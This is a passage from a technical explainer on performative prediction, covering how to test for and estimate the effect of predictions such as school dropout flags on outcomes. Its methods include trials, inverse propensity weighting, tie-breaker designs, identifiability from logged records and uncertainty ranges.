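To test the last two classes, Gower-Winter and Krempl added simulated effects to six ordinary datasets, on breast cancer, diabetes, income, Kickstarter projects, Titanic passengers and loans. They ran OPAB on a random tenth of each. In the income data, with about 3,200 people in the sample, OPAB detected model-based effects across a range of strengths. In the breast cancer data, with only about 57, it missed many effects. These experiments are a reasonable check on the sample sizes, but they don't show how real people respond to predictions.

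The paper's only real responses come from the Open Bandit dataset, a log from the online fashion store ZOZOTOWN. For part of the log, the store placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. Gower-Winter and Krempl treated left and right as the two predictions and a click as the outcome. In the full data, position had a statistically significant effect on clicks for men (p = 0.014) but not for women (p = 0.87). The effect for men was tiny, and clicks were rare. OPAB detected it in 52 percent of random samples of 100,000 records and 9 percent of samples of 10,000.

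Discarding most of the records without a click raised the detection rate for men in samples of 1,000 from 5 to 23 percent. But that would not make a trial smaller, because nobody knows which records to discard until people have received random predictions and responded. Gower-Winter and Krempl also use the women's data to measure false alarms, although a p-value of 0.87 doesn't establish that there was no effect. The position of a jacket on a web page is also, at best, a rough proxy for a prediction about a person.

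OPAB can miss a large effect if the effect differs between people. In an example from Kim and Perdomo, a feature $x$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and so is the prediction $\hat y$. The chance of the outcome is $1/2 + \beta x\hat y$. A prediction of 1 therefore raises the chance for half of the people and lowers it for the other half. Both trial groups have an outcome rate of 50 percent, so no sample size would reveal the effect. Testing people with $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ separately would reveal it.

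The test also compares one prediction with another, not with no prediction. Suppose every pupil in the trial meets a counsellor, who tells them whether the system classifies them as at risk. If the meeting prevents dropouts but the message makes no difference, OPAB will detect no effect, even though ordinary test error on old records will still differ from performative risk.

### Measuring the constants of a linear label shift

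To measure the constants, a trial needs a third arm in which the school sees no prediction. It also needs at least two groups of pupils with different baseline risks, because a line has both a slope and an intercept. The school can form these groups from anything it recorded before the trial, such as attendance. Suppose it finds these dropout rates:

| Group | No prediction | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
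| Good attendance | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Poor attendance | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Under a linear label shift, the flagged rate is $a_1$ times the baseline rate plus $a_2$, so

$$a_1 = \frac{0.30-0.10}{0.60-0.20} = 0.5, \qquad a_2 = 0.10 - 0.5\times 0.20 = 0.$$

The arm in which the school sees "not at risk" gives $a_3$ and $a_4$ in the same way. This works even if pupils within a group have very different risks, because a linear rule with the same constants for everyone also holds for group averages.

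A third group tests whether the shift is linear. If pupils with very poor attendance have a baseline rate of 0.90, their flagged rate should be 0.45. The test works best when the third group's baseline rate is far from the other two. Suppose the flag halves the odds of dropping out, and pupils within each group have the same risk. The flagged rates in the first two groups would be 0.11 and 0.43. The line through them predicts 0.67 at a baseline of 0.90, where the true rate is 0.82. At a baseline of 0.40, the line predicts 0.27 and the true rate is 0.25, a gap that few trials could detect. With 250 pupils in each arm of each group, the standard error of the larger gap is about 0.08, so the test would detect even that gap only about half the time.

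The estimated constants can go straight into the PER. In the pupil example, if unflagged pupils are unaffected, the PER is

$$0.55 - 0.3\,a_1 - 0.4\,a_2,$$

where 0.3 is the share of old records with a flag and a dropout, and 0.4 is the share with a flag. The constants only ever appear multiplied by such shares. When two estimates are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages. So if the estimates of the constants are unbiased and come from different pupils than the old records, the PER stays unbiased. If the same pupils supply both, the errors are related and the argument fails.

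The slope above is slightly biased because its denominator is also an estimate. With 250 pupils in each of the four cells of the table, $a_1$ would average about 0.505 instead of 0.5. This bias is negligible next to the standard error of 0.10, and it almost disappears if the baseline rates come from a large set of old records from similar pupils. Forcing the estimates into their permitted range can cause a larger bias. When $a_2$ is zero, about half of its estimates will be negative, and replacing those with zero would make the average too high.

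The choice of groups also affects precision. The 400 pupils whom the candidate flags have an average baseline risk of 0.75, and the PER depends on the fitted line's height there. With groups at 0.20 and 0.60, the analyst has to extend the line beyond the data. With 250 pupils per cell, errors in $a_1$ and $a_2$ raise the standard error of the PER from 0.013 to about 0.022. Groups on either side of 0.75 would give a more precise estimate.

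### Estimating the risk directly

With trial data, an analyst can also skip the constants. About half of the pupils will happen to have received the prediction that the candidate would have given them. Their outcomes are what the candidate would have produced, so the analyst can keep these pupils, ignore the rest, and correct for the chance of a match. This is inverse propensity weighting. If $e(\hat y\mid x)$ is the probability that the trial gave the prediction $\hat y$ to someone with features $x$, the estimate is

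$$PR_n(h) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\mathbf{1}\{\hat Y_i = h(X_i)\}}{e(\hat Y_i\mid X_i)}\;\ell(h;X_i,Y_i).$$

To see that it is unbiased, consider a pupil with features $x$. The trial prediction equals $h(x)$ with probability $e(h(x)\mid x)$, and otherwise the pupil contributes zero. If it does match, the outcome follows the distribution that it would have after deployment, so the average loss is $\mathbb{E}[\ell(h;x,Y)\mid \hat Y = h(x)]$. The expected contribution is therefore

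$$e(h(x)\mid x)\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(h;x,Y)\mid \hat Y=h(x)]}{e(h(x)\mid x)} = \mathbb{E}[\ell(h;x,Y)\mid \hat Y=h(x)].$$

Averaging over pupils gives $PR(h)$.

Kim and Perdomo prove this for predictions that are all equally likely, and note that it extends to other known probabilities. They credit the result to earlier work, especially on contextual bandits, which are algorithms that choose an action for each user and learn only how that action turned out. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) describes how to evaluate an algorithm without bias from logs in which every option was equally likely. Its method must discard additional records when the probabilities are unequal. The estimator in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) instead divides by the probability, as above,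 so a company can evaluate a new search policy without running it on users.

The proof needs no linear shift and no baseline probability, but it does rely on these assumptions:

- The trial assigned predictions at random, with known probabilities that depend only on recorded features.
- Every prediction that the candidate would give a person had a positive chance of going to such a person in the trial.
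- A pupil's outcome depends on their own prediction, not on who else got a flag or on what produced it.
- The trial pupils come from the population in which the school will use the candidate, and deployment won't change their features.
- The analyst fixed the candidate before looking at the trial outcomes, and every pupil's outcome is available.

When the outcome is dropout, the last condition can take years to meet. A school that analyses only the outcomes it already has will overrepresent pupils who drop out early.

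In the pupil example, suppose a trial with 1,000 pupils uses a fair coin, and help halves dropout. The candidate would flag 400 pupils, and about 200 of them get a flag. Their dropout rate is 37.5 percent, so 125 of them stay and count as errors. The candidate would leave the other 600 alone, and about 300 of them get no flag. Of these, 75 drop out and also count as errors. Each of these 200 errors counts double, so the estimate is $400/1000 = 0.40$, the same as the PER.

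Each pupil contributes 2 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. The variance is $4\times0.2-0.4^2 = 0.64$, and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.64/1000}$, or about 0.025. That is about twice the PER's 0.013, so direct estimation would need about four times as many pupils to be equally precise. With a fair coin, the plain error rate among the 500 or so pupils who match is slightly more precise, with a standard error of about 0.022. It is also unbiased, because every pupil is equally likely to match.

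But the PER's standard error of 0.013 assumes that the constants are known. If they come from a trial of 1,000 pupils like the one above, the standard error is also about 0.022, and the PER still depends on the shift being linear. Direct estimation is therefore usually the better use of a trial for a single candidate in a single school. Measuring the constants makes more sense when there are far more old records than trial pupils, or when the candidate uses features that the trial didn't record.

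### Reusing one trial for many candidates and goals

Kim and Perdomo give a sample size that lets an analyst evaluate many candidates on the same trial while keeping every estimate within a chosen margin at once. With two possible predictions, a loss between 0 and 1, a margin of five percentage points and 95 percent confidence, the sample size is about 11,800 people for one candidate and 33,900 for a thousand. Deploying the thousand candidates in turn would require a new group of people for each. Kim and Perdomo weren't aiming for the smallest possible numbers, and Hoeffding's inequality, on which their bound rests, requires only a quarter as many people, or about 3,000 and 8,500.

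A school can also change the loss after the trial. If it cares more about dropouts than accuracy, it can assign a loss of 1 to every dropout and 0 to everyone else. Among the matching pupils in the example, 75 flagged and 75 unflagged pupils dropped out. Counting each of these dropouts twice gives an estimated dropout rate of 0.30 under the candidate, compared with 0.45 without any flags.

Kim and Perdomo were mainly interested in this choice between goals. They distinguish forecasting, where the aim is to be right, from steering, where the aim is a good outcome. They want a single model $\tilde p(x,\hat y)$ of how people respond to each prediction, which would work for any loss in a chosen set without retraining. A decision-maker could use it to pick the prediction with the lowest expected loss for each person, and do about as well as the best rule in some reference class. Kim and Perdomo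 call such a model a performative omnipredictor.

They prove that such a model always exists and that its complexity doesn't depend on how complicated people's real responses are. Their algorithm starts with a probability of 1/2 for everyone. It then looks for a rule and a loss where the model's expected loss differs from the real one by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and corrects the model there. The algorithm estimates the real losses from trial data by inverse propensity weighting. With two predictions and losses up to 1, it needs at most $2/\varepsilon^2$ corrections, or 200 for a tolerance of 0.1. The result covers only yes-or-no outcomes.

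### The ethics of random predictions

In the example, a fair coin would leave about 200 of the 400 high-risk pupils without a flag, and about 300 of the others would get help they were less likely to need. If help halves dropout for everyone who gets it, the school could expect about 338 dropouts in the trial, compared with 450 with no flags and 300 if it deployed the candidate.

Whether this is acceptable depends largely on what people already know. A school that doesn't know whether its help works isn't withholding a proven benefit. However, *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental findings that early warning systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. If the school planned to offer the same kind of help that worked in those studies, it would be hard to justify using a fair coin to decide which high-risk pupils receive it.

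Flags can also harm pupils. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction continues an old stigma against the "dropout", however accurate the system is. A random flag would attach that label to pupils who have shown no sign of trouble. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues mention the Pygmalion effect, the finding that high expectations improve performance, and low expectations may plausibly worsen it. A school could reduce this risk by sending flags only to a counsellor, who offers help without mentioning a prediction. The trial would then measure the effect of the offer without the label, so the school would have to use the candidate in the same way for the result to apply.

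Random flags also mislead teachers about what a flag means. Telling teachers that some flags are random, without saying which, is more honest, but it may weaken their response.

Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that if effects are subtle and trials are costly or unethical, it may be inappropriate to deploy a model unless some other method can detect the effects. This seems too strict as a general rule, because an effect too small for a large trial to detect will usually make little difference to the error rate. The suggestion is more persuasive where a small average effect could hide serious harm to one group.

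### Randomising only near the threshold

A less drastic design flags pupils at clearly high risk, does not flag those at clearly low risk, and randomises only those in between. Statisticians call this a tie-breaker design. *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2021) traces the idea to Campbell's 1969 proposal to randomise only among people exactly at the threshold. Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, describe a study of student aid in Nebraska in which the top-ranked students received aid, the bottom-ranked students did not, and a lottery decided for the middle group.

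Owen and Varian worked out what the lottery adds. They compare it with a regression discontinuity design, in which everyone above a threshold gets the treatment and nobody below it does. Their model fits one straight line to the outcomes of treated people and another to those of untreated people, with half of all people treated. If people's ranks are evenly spread and a share $\Delta$ in the middle enters the lottery, the design is

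$$1 + 3\Delta^2(2-\Delta^2)$$

times as efficient, meaning that the estimated effect has a variance smaller by this factor. A lottery for everyone is 4 times as efficient as no lottery, and a lottery for the middle half is about 2.3 times as efficient. If scores follow a normal distribution instead, the full lottery's advantage is 2.75. These figures depend on the straight lines being right, since outside the middle group there is nobody with the same score and the other treatment.

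This lack of overlap limits which candidates' performative risk the trial can estimate. Inverse propensity weighting works for a candidate that assigns the same flags as the trial wherever there was no lottery, such as any cutoff inside the middle range of the same risk score. It fails for a candidate that would flag even a few pupils from the bottom group, because no one in that group was flagged in the trial. The design is also poorly suited to measuring $a_1$, since pupils in the lottery all have similar baseline risks. Halving the gap between two groups' baseline rates roughly doubles the standard error of the slope.

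As a remedy, Owen and Varian mention replacing the probabilities 0 and 1 with $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$, so that everyone has some chance of either treatment. A simpler design may be enough. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) proves that if the chance of treatment is not allowed to fall as the score rises, there is always an optimal design with one probability below some threshold and a higher one above it.

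Suppose the trial flags each of the candidate's 400 high-risk pupils with probability 0.8 and each of the other 600 with probability 0.2. Only about 80 high-risk pupils now go without a flag, and the expected number of dropouts falls from 338 to 315. The standard error for the candidate also falls, from 0.025 to about 0.018, because more pupils receive the prediction it would have given them. But this brings the trial much closer to deploying the candidate and makes the records less useful for evaluating other candidates. For a rule that flags everyone, the standard error would rise from 0.031 to 0.048, because each flagged low-risk pupil would have to represent five low-risk pupils.

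## Using records collected under an earlier model

Many schools that want a better dropout model already use an earlier one. The outcomes in their records include the effect of that model's flags, so the records don't show the baseline probability that the PER requires.

Suppose an earlier model flagged 400 of 1,000 pupils, and the help they received halved their dropout rate. A new candidate model would flag 300 of those pupils but not the other 100, and would also flag 100 pupils whom the earlier model did not flag.

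| Earlier model | Candidate | Pupils | Dropouts in the records | Dropouts under the candidate | Candidate's errors after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | 300 | 130 | 130 | 170 |
| Flag | No flag | 100 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| No flag | Flag | 100 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| No flag | No flag | 500 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Total** | | **1,000** | **300** | **295** | **385** |

The candidate's performative risk is 0.385. Its ordinary test error on these records is 0.34, and the difference is due entirely to the 200 pupils on whom the two models disagree. The PER with constants (0.5, 0, 1, 0) overestimates the risk at 0.43, mainly because it halves dropout a second time among the 300 pupils who had already received help.

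If the school knows the constants and which pupils had a flag, it can correct for this. Let $q$ be the dropout probability under the earlier prediction, with multiplier $a$ and constant $b$, and let $a'$ and $b'$ be the values for the candidate's prediction. The new probability is

$$\frac{a'}{a}\,(q-b)+b'.$$

This formula is linear in $q$, so the analyst can again replace $q$ with the recorded outcome and get an unbiased estimate. Each recorded dropout among the pupils who lose their flag counts as 2, which turns 20 errors into the correct 40. The formula fails when $a$ is zero, because if help prevented every dropout, the records would not show who had been at risk.

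*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) simulated that extreme case. The first model triggered an action that always prevented the bad outcome, and the share of people with that outcome fell from about one half to about 3 percent. A second model, trained on the resulting records, predicted that the people who had needed the action were safe. Deploying it would have raised the share by about 47 percentage points.

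Usually the school doesn't know the constants, so it has to find out whether it can learn from the old records how pupils respond to a flag.

### The causal diagram and the extrapolation loss

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues gave the first statement of when such records are sufficient. Their causal diagram has three arrows:

$$X \to \hat Y, \qquad X \to Y, \qquad \hat Y \to Y.$$

A pupil's features $X$ determine the prediction $\hat Y$, and both affect the outcome $Y$. No arrow leads back to the features, and the diagram leaves out interference, where one pupil's prediction affects another's outcome. The target is

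$$M(x,\hat y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y \mid X=x,\ \mathrm{do}(\hat Y=\hat y)\,\big].$$

The "do" means that someone sets the prediction, as in a trial. If $Y$ is 1 for a dropout and 0 otherwise, $M(x,h(x))$ is the shifted probability $\tilde p_h(x)$, which we can use to calculate a candidate model's performative risk.

To measure the cost of ignoring the earlier predictions, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that the average outcome is $g_1(x)+\alpha\hat y$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the effect. An analyst who fits a model to features and outcomes alone will learn $g_1(x)+\alpha f_{\text{old}}(x)$, where $f_{\text{old}}$ is the earlier model. After a new model $f_{\text{new}}$ replaces it, the average outcome is $g_1(x)+\alpha f_{\text{new}}(x)$. Under squared loss, the fitted model's expected loss therefore increases by

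$$\alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f_{\text{new}}(X)-f_{\text{old}}(X))^2\big].$$

Their Proposition 1 extends this to other smooth, strongly convex losses, for which the increase lies between two fixed multiples of the same quantity.

Suppose pupils hear their predicted exam score, and each extra predicted point raises the actual score by half a point. If the new predictions differ from the old ones by 4 points for every pupil, a model fitted to the old records will be off by 2 points, which adds 4 to its squared loss, while a difference of 8 points adds 16.

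### Why a deterministic model leaves the effect unidentified

One approach is to include the earlier prediction as an input and estimate its effect with a regression. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call this "predicting from predictions". It fails if the earlier model always gave the same prediction to people with the same features.

Suppose the true outcome is $Y = x+\hat y$ and the earlier model always predicted $\hat y = 2x$. Because $x$ and $\hat y$ are perfectly correlated in the records, the formulas $Y=3x$ and $Y=1.5\,\hat y$ fit them as well as the true formula does. But if a new model predicts 0 for someone with $x=1$, the true formula gives an outcome of 1, while the other two give 3 and 0.

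An effect is identifiable if only one answer is compatible with the assumptions and unlimited data. Proposition 3 shows that the effect of a deterministic model's predictions is not identifiable without further assumptions. The function $M(x, f_{\text{old}}(x))$, which ignores the new prediction, always fits the records as well as the true function does. In the pupil example, a 37.5 percent dropout rate among flagged pupils could mean that help halved a rate of 75 percent or that it did nothing. If the candidate model removes those flags, the rate will be 75 percent in the first case and 37.5 percent in the second.

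This is a common problem, since risk scores are often deterministic functions of the features, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* points out. Two recent papers use other sources of variation. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses records from other domains. A school could use records from a district with a different cutoff, if pupils in both districts respond to flags the same way. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) uses the randomness in what users click, which has no obvious equivalent in a school.

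Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe three situations in which records from a single earlier model are enough.

### Random predictions

If the earlier predictions were partly random, the records resemble those of a trial. The effect is identifiable for any candidate that meets the same overlap condition, and the school can use inverse propensity weighting if it knows the probability of each prediction.

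The randomness can come from an experiment or from the noise that some organisations add to predictions to protect the privacy of the people in the training data. Laplace noise, a common choice, can produce any value, so it provides overlap for every candidate. Noise with a limited range only allows conclusions about candidates whose predictions are close to the earlier model's.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that a little noise was enough in their simulations, but they had about 200,000 records. In a linear model whose outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 around their average, the standard error of the estimated effect is about $1/(s\sqrt n)$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise in the predictions and $n$ is the number of records. With $s=0.1$, the standard error is 0.02 for 200,000 records and 0.32 for 1,000. An effect of 0.5 would be obvious in the larger dataset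 and hard to detect in the smaller one.

More noise makes the estimate more precise but the predictions worse. A lender, for instance, would have to set interest rates partly at random, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say regulation currently prevents. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) proves that if nothing is known about the future model or about outcomes, choosing uniformly at random minimises the worst-case error of inverse propensity weighting. A school that has some idea of either can do better with unequal probabilities.

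### An earlier model more complex than the outcome

Even a deterministic model can reveal its effect if its predictions vary with the features in a way that the outcome otherwise would not. In an example from Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, the outcome is $\alpha x+\beta\hat y$ and the earlier model predicts $\hat y=\gamma x^2+\xi x$. The records therefore show

$$Y=(\alpha+\beta\xi)\,x+\beta\gamma\,x^2.$$

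The analyst knows $\gamma$ and $\xi$ from the earlier model. If the direct effect of $x$ is linear, any curvature in the records must come from the prediction. Suppose $\gamma=1$, $\xi=2$ and the records follow $2x+0.5x^2$. Then $\beta=0.5$ and $\alpha=2-0.5\times2=1$. If $\gamma$ were zero, the analyst could identify only the sum $\alpha+\beta\xi$.

Proposition 5 generalises this to outcomes of the form $g_1(x)+\alpha\hat y$. The analyst must know a class of functions that contains $g_1$, and no function in that class may be a multiple of the earlier model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call an earlier model that meets this second condition overparameterised relative to the outcome.

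This method relies on an assumption that the analyst can't test with the records. Suppose the direct effect is really $x+0.3x^2$. The records then follow $2x+0.8x^2$, and the analyst concludes that $\beta=0.8$ and $\alpha=0.4$, which is wrong even though it fits the records perfectly.

This mistake seems likely in practice. The earlier model was trained to predict outcomes, so if its predictions are curved, the most natural explanation is that the outcomes were curved too. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues are more optimistic, because they see no reason for performative effects to resemble the relationship between features and outcomes. They may be right, but the method also requires the earlier model to differ in shape from the direct effect of the features, which it was probably trained to approximate.

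### A cutoff and separable effects

Dropout flags usually depend on a cutoff, so a school can use a regression discontinuity design. Pupils just above and just below the cutoff have almost the same risk. If dropout would otherwise change smoothly with the risk score, a jump at the cutoff is the effect of the flag.

The jump by itself gives the effect only for pupils near the cutoff. To extend it to all pupils, Proposition 6 assumes that the effects of $x$ and $\hat y$ are separable, so that the average outcome is $g_1(x)+g_2(\hat y)$. This means a flag changes every pupil's dropout probability by the same number of percentage points.

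Help that halves dropout violates this assumption. Suppose the cutoff is at a baseline risk of 50 percent, so the dropout rate just above it falls to 25 percent. An analyst who assumes separable effects will add 25 points to the 37.5 percent rate among all flagged pupils and estimate their baseline at 62.5 percent instead of the true 75 percent. The analyst will also predict that flagging an unflagged pupil with a 10 percent risk would lower the risk to −15 percent.

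A linear label shift may be more plausible here, but one jump can't determine both $a_1$ and $a_2$. If the school assumes that flags never cause dropouts and that unflagged pupils are unaffected, then $a_2=0$, and the ratio of the two rates at the cutoff gives $a_1=25/50=0.5$. The school can then use the conversion formula from the start of this section.

The Wisconsin study by Perdomo and colleagues shows how much data this design needs. The state's system predicted each pupil's chance of graduating on time and assigned a high-risk label if the prediction, plus a margin of about 0.03, was below 0.785. The researchers compared pupils within 0.01 of that cutoff. Of the roughly 215,000 pupils in the four cohorts, only 1,888 entered the comparison between moderate and high risk.

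About 17 percent of pupils with a moderate-risk label did not graduate on time. If the rate was the same just outside the high-risk group, the study's estimate of a 4.8-point improvement corresponds roughly to a multiplier of 0.72. The 95 percent interval for the multiplier would run from about 0.32 to 1.12, so the label might have prevented two thirds of the failures to graduate on time, or it might have caused additional ones.

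Widening the comparison would include more pupils but increase the bias. Perdomo and colleagues fitted a straight line on each side of the cutoff, and that method's bias is proportional to the square of the width. Halving the width cuts the bias to about a quarter, but discards half the records and raises the standard error by about 41 percent.

### Experiments with Census data

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on 195,665 records from a Census income dataset for California. They used real features but simulated the effect of predictions, so the experiments test the method, not how people respond.

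They fitted an earlier model to the original incomes and a very different new model to randomly shuffled incomes. They then generated outcomes as a linear function of the features, plus $\alpha$ times the prediction and random noise. They trained an analyst's model on outcomes under the earlier model, both with and without the earlier predictions as an input, and used it to predict outcomes under the new model.

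| Earlier predictions | Features only | Features and logged predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and deterministic | Error grew with $\alpha$ | Large error at every $\alpha$ |
| Linear with random noise | Error grew with $\alpha$ | About as good as training on outcomes under the new model |
| Included squared features | Error grew with $\alpha$ | About as good as training on outcomes under the new model |
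| Rounded to four values | Error grew with $\alpha$ | About as good as training on outcomes under the new model |

With the linear, deterministic model, adding the prediction as an input increased the error. The earlier predictions were almost equal to the direct effect of the features, $b(x)$, so the outcomes were about $(1+\alpha)$ times the prediction, and the analyst's model learned this relationship. Under the new model it predicted $(1+\alpha)f_{\text{new}}(x)$, while the true average was $b(x)+\alpha f_{\text{new}}(x)$, so its error was $f_{\text{new}}(x)-b(x)$. Without the prediction as an input, the error was $\alpha$ times as large. At $\alpha=0.5$, using the logged predictions naively therefore doubled the error.

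In a further test, the outcome was set to the prediction with some probability and otherwise kept its original label. Logged predictions still helped in most cases, even though the analyst's model had the wrong form. However, the prediction's effect on the outcome was separable, since it added the same amount to everyone's outcome probability, so the test provides little evidence about help that works better for some pupils than for others.

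Gower-Winter and Krempl also added the prediction as an input, in a simulation with breast cancer data. Their model estimated the outcome under each possible prediction, then chose the prediction most likely to come true. This improved accuracy considerably for some effects, especially where one label was much more common than the other. The results were very different when the same model instead chose whichever prediction made a particular outcome most likely.

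### Consistent, but not generally unbiased

The analyst estimates a candidate's performative risk by fitting $\hat M(x,\hat y)$ to the logged records, substituting the candidate's predictions for $\hat y$, and averaging the expected losses. If the identifying assumptions hold and the fitting method can learn the true $M$, the estimate is consistent, meaning it approaches the true risk as the number of records grows.

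With a finite sample, this plug-in estimate usually has some bias from the fit, even though the risk is identifiable from unlimited data. Inverse propensity weighting is an exception, and so is ordinary least squares in the quadratic example, provided that the direct effect is a straight line.

The estimate also becomes less reliable as the candidate moves further from the earlier model. With 5,000 records, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that both the error and its variability grew with the distance between the two models' predictions. They recommend small changes to the model in use, which is sensible because the risk estimate for a candidate that changes 20 flags depends on the estimated effect for only those 20 pupils.

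If none of the assumptions is credible, earlier data may still narrow the possible effect to a range. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses trial data from an old model to bound the effect of a new one. One of its assumptions is that a correct prediction leads to outcomes at least as good as a wrong one would, all else being equal.

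### Logging the response to a prediction

Boeken and colleagues suggest another solution for cases where a prediction affects the outcome only through an action, such as tutoring. The effect of the action may be identifiable even if the earlier model was deterministic, because counsellors don't always follow the flags. If $A$ is the action, the average outcome under a new model is

$$\sum_a P_{\text{new}}(A=a\mid x)\;\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x, A=a].$$

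Suppose the earlier model never flagged a certain group of pupils, but counsellors tutored 10 percent of them anyway. Of the tutored pupils, 30 percent dropped out, compared with 60 percent of the rest. If flagging the group would lead counsellors to tutor 80 percent of it, the estimated dropout rate is $0.8\times30+0.2\times60=36$ percent.

Boeken and colleagues use a medical example to propose a way of obtaining figures like the 80 percent. One doctor sees the new prediction and records what treatment they would prescribe, while a second doctor, who hasn't seen it, decides the actual treatment. A school could do the same with two counsellors. In the simulation described earlier, this kind of information was enough to reject the harmful retrained model before deployment.

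The method fails if the flag also affects pupils directly, for instance by discouraging them. It also requires a record of everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. If counsellors tutored the unflagged pupils whose parents asked for help, those pupils may have been less likely to drop out anyway. And each action that the new model would prompt must have been taken before with similar pupils. The school can't check the first two conditions against outcomes under the new model, because it has no such outcomes yet.

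### What to log

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that benchmark datasets rarely include the predictions people received. A school that is already using a model can make its records much more useful for evaluating the next one by keeping the following:

- **The prediction as people saw it.** This includes the flag, the underlying score and the cutoff, after any rounding or added noise.
- **The model version and the features it used.** With a saved copy of a deterministic model, the school can reconstruct missing predictions, but only from the features as they were at the time.
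- **The probability of each possible prediction,** if any part of the assignment was random. Reconstructing it later may be impossible.
- **Whether anyone looked at the prediction.** Wisconsin had log-in data for its online portal, so Perdomo and colleagues could restrict their analysis to districts that used the system.
- **The help each pupil received, and why.** The reasons should include information that the counsellor had and the model did not.
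- **The outcome and its date.** Pupils who move away or whose outcome is unknown should stay in the records, marked as missing.
- **When and where the model was in use.** Records from before its introduction, or from schools that never adopted it, may be the only direct evidence of the baseline.

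## Reporting a range when the shift is only partly known

A school may know only roughly how well its help works. Suppose that, based on several evaluations of similar programmes, it expects 40 to 80 percent of a flagged pupil's dropout risk to remain after help. It is also confident that flags never cause dropouts and that unflagged pupils' risk stays the same. Then $a_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and the other constants are $a_2 = 0$, $a_3 = 1$ and $a_4 = 0$.

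Because the PER is linear in the constants, its highest and lowest values occur at the ends of the constants' intervals. In the pupil example, the PER equals $0.55 - 0.3\,a_1$, so the estimate ranges from 0.31 to 0.43 before accounting for sampling error.

If all four constants are uncertain, the PER for the same records is

$$0.4\,(1-a_2) - 0.3\,a_1 + 0.15\,a_3 + 0.6\,a_4.$$

It is highest when $a_1$ and $a_2$ are as low as possible and $a_3$ and $a_4$ are as high as possible. An interval of length 0.1 for $a_4$ adds 0.06 to the width of the range, twice as much as an interval of the same length for $a_1$, because $a_4$ applies to all 600 unflagged pupils. So the school may learn more from studying what happens to unflagged pupils than from evaluating its tutoring again.

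Stating intervals for the flip rates from the cost table is usually better than stating them for the constants $a_1$ and $a_2$. Suppose help prevents between 20 and 60 percent of dropouts among flagged pupils, and the flag drives out between 0 and 10 percent of those who would have stayed. The PER then ranges from 0.30 to 0.43. Translating these rates into separate intervals for $a_1$ (0.3 to 0.8) and $a_2$ (0 to 0.1) gives a wider range, from 0.27 to 0.46, because it includes combinations the school has already ruled out. For example, $a_1 = 0.8$ and $a_2 = 0.1$ together would mean that help prevents only 10 percent of dropouts.

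To allow for sampling error, the school can extend the range by 1.96 standard errors at each end. With 1,000 records, the range widens from 0.31–0.43 to 0.285–0.456. With 100,000 records, it would still be 0.307–0.433. If the interval for $a_1$ is a 95 percent confidence interval from a trial, it may not contain the true $a_1$, and the sampling error may also exceed its margin, so the combined range is only guaranteed to contain the true risk 90 percent of the time.

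Since a higher error can again mean fewer dropouts, the school should report both ranges. It can expect 270 dropouts per 1,000 pupils at $a_1 = 0.4$ and 390 at $a_1 = 0.8$.

### Choosing a predictor when the constants are uncertain

Suppose the school also has a more cautious candidate that flags 300 pupils. In the old records, 240 of those pupils dropped out, as did 210 of the 700 it leaves unflagged. The candidate's PER is $0.51 - 0.24\,a_1$.

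| Multiplier $a_1$ | PER of the original candidate | PER of the cautious candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.430 | 0.414 |
| 0.6 | 0.370 | 0.366 |
| 0.8 | 0.310 | 0.318 |

If both flags lead to the same help, $a_1$ is the same for both candidates, so the school should compare them within each row, even though their ranges overlap almost completely. The difference within a row is never more than 0.016, and the ranking changes at $a_1 = 2/3$.

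Kirev and colleagues prove a general bound on the extra performative risk that such uncertainty can cause. Let $\epsilon$ be the total length of the four intervals. The analyst picks any value from each interval, computes the PER with those values, and chooses the predictor with the lowest result. By their Theorem 4.2, with high probability, this predictor's performative risk exceeds the lowest in the class by at most $2\epsilon$ plus terms that shrink as the number of records grows. Using the midpoints of the intervals reduces $2\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$.

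These limits hold because wrong constants change any predictor's PER by at most $\epsilon$, so the chosen predictor may look better than it is by up to $\epsilon$, and the best one may look worse by the same amount. But a wrong constant shifts every predictor's PER in the same direction, so part of the error cancels when predictors are compared. This halves both limits, to $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon/2$. Even then, the limit for midpoints is 0.2 in the pupil example, where choosing the cautious candidate at $a_1 = 0.6$ would add at most 0.008 to the risk.

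Some of this excess risk is unavoidable. For any method of choosing a predictor from a class with at least two members, there is a population and a set of constants within the intervals for which the method has at least a 50 percent chance of choosing a predictor whose performative risk is at least $\epsilon/4$ above the lowest (Kirev and colleagues, Proposition 4.1).

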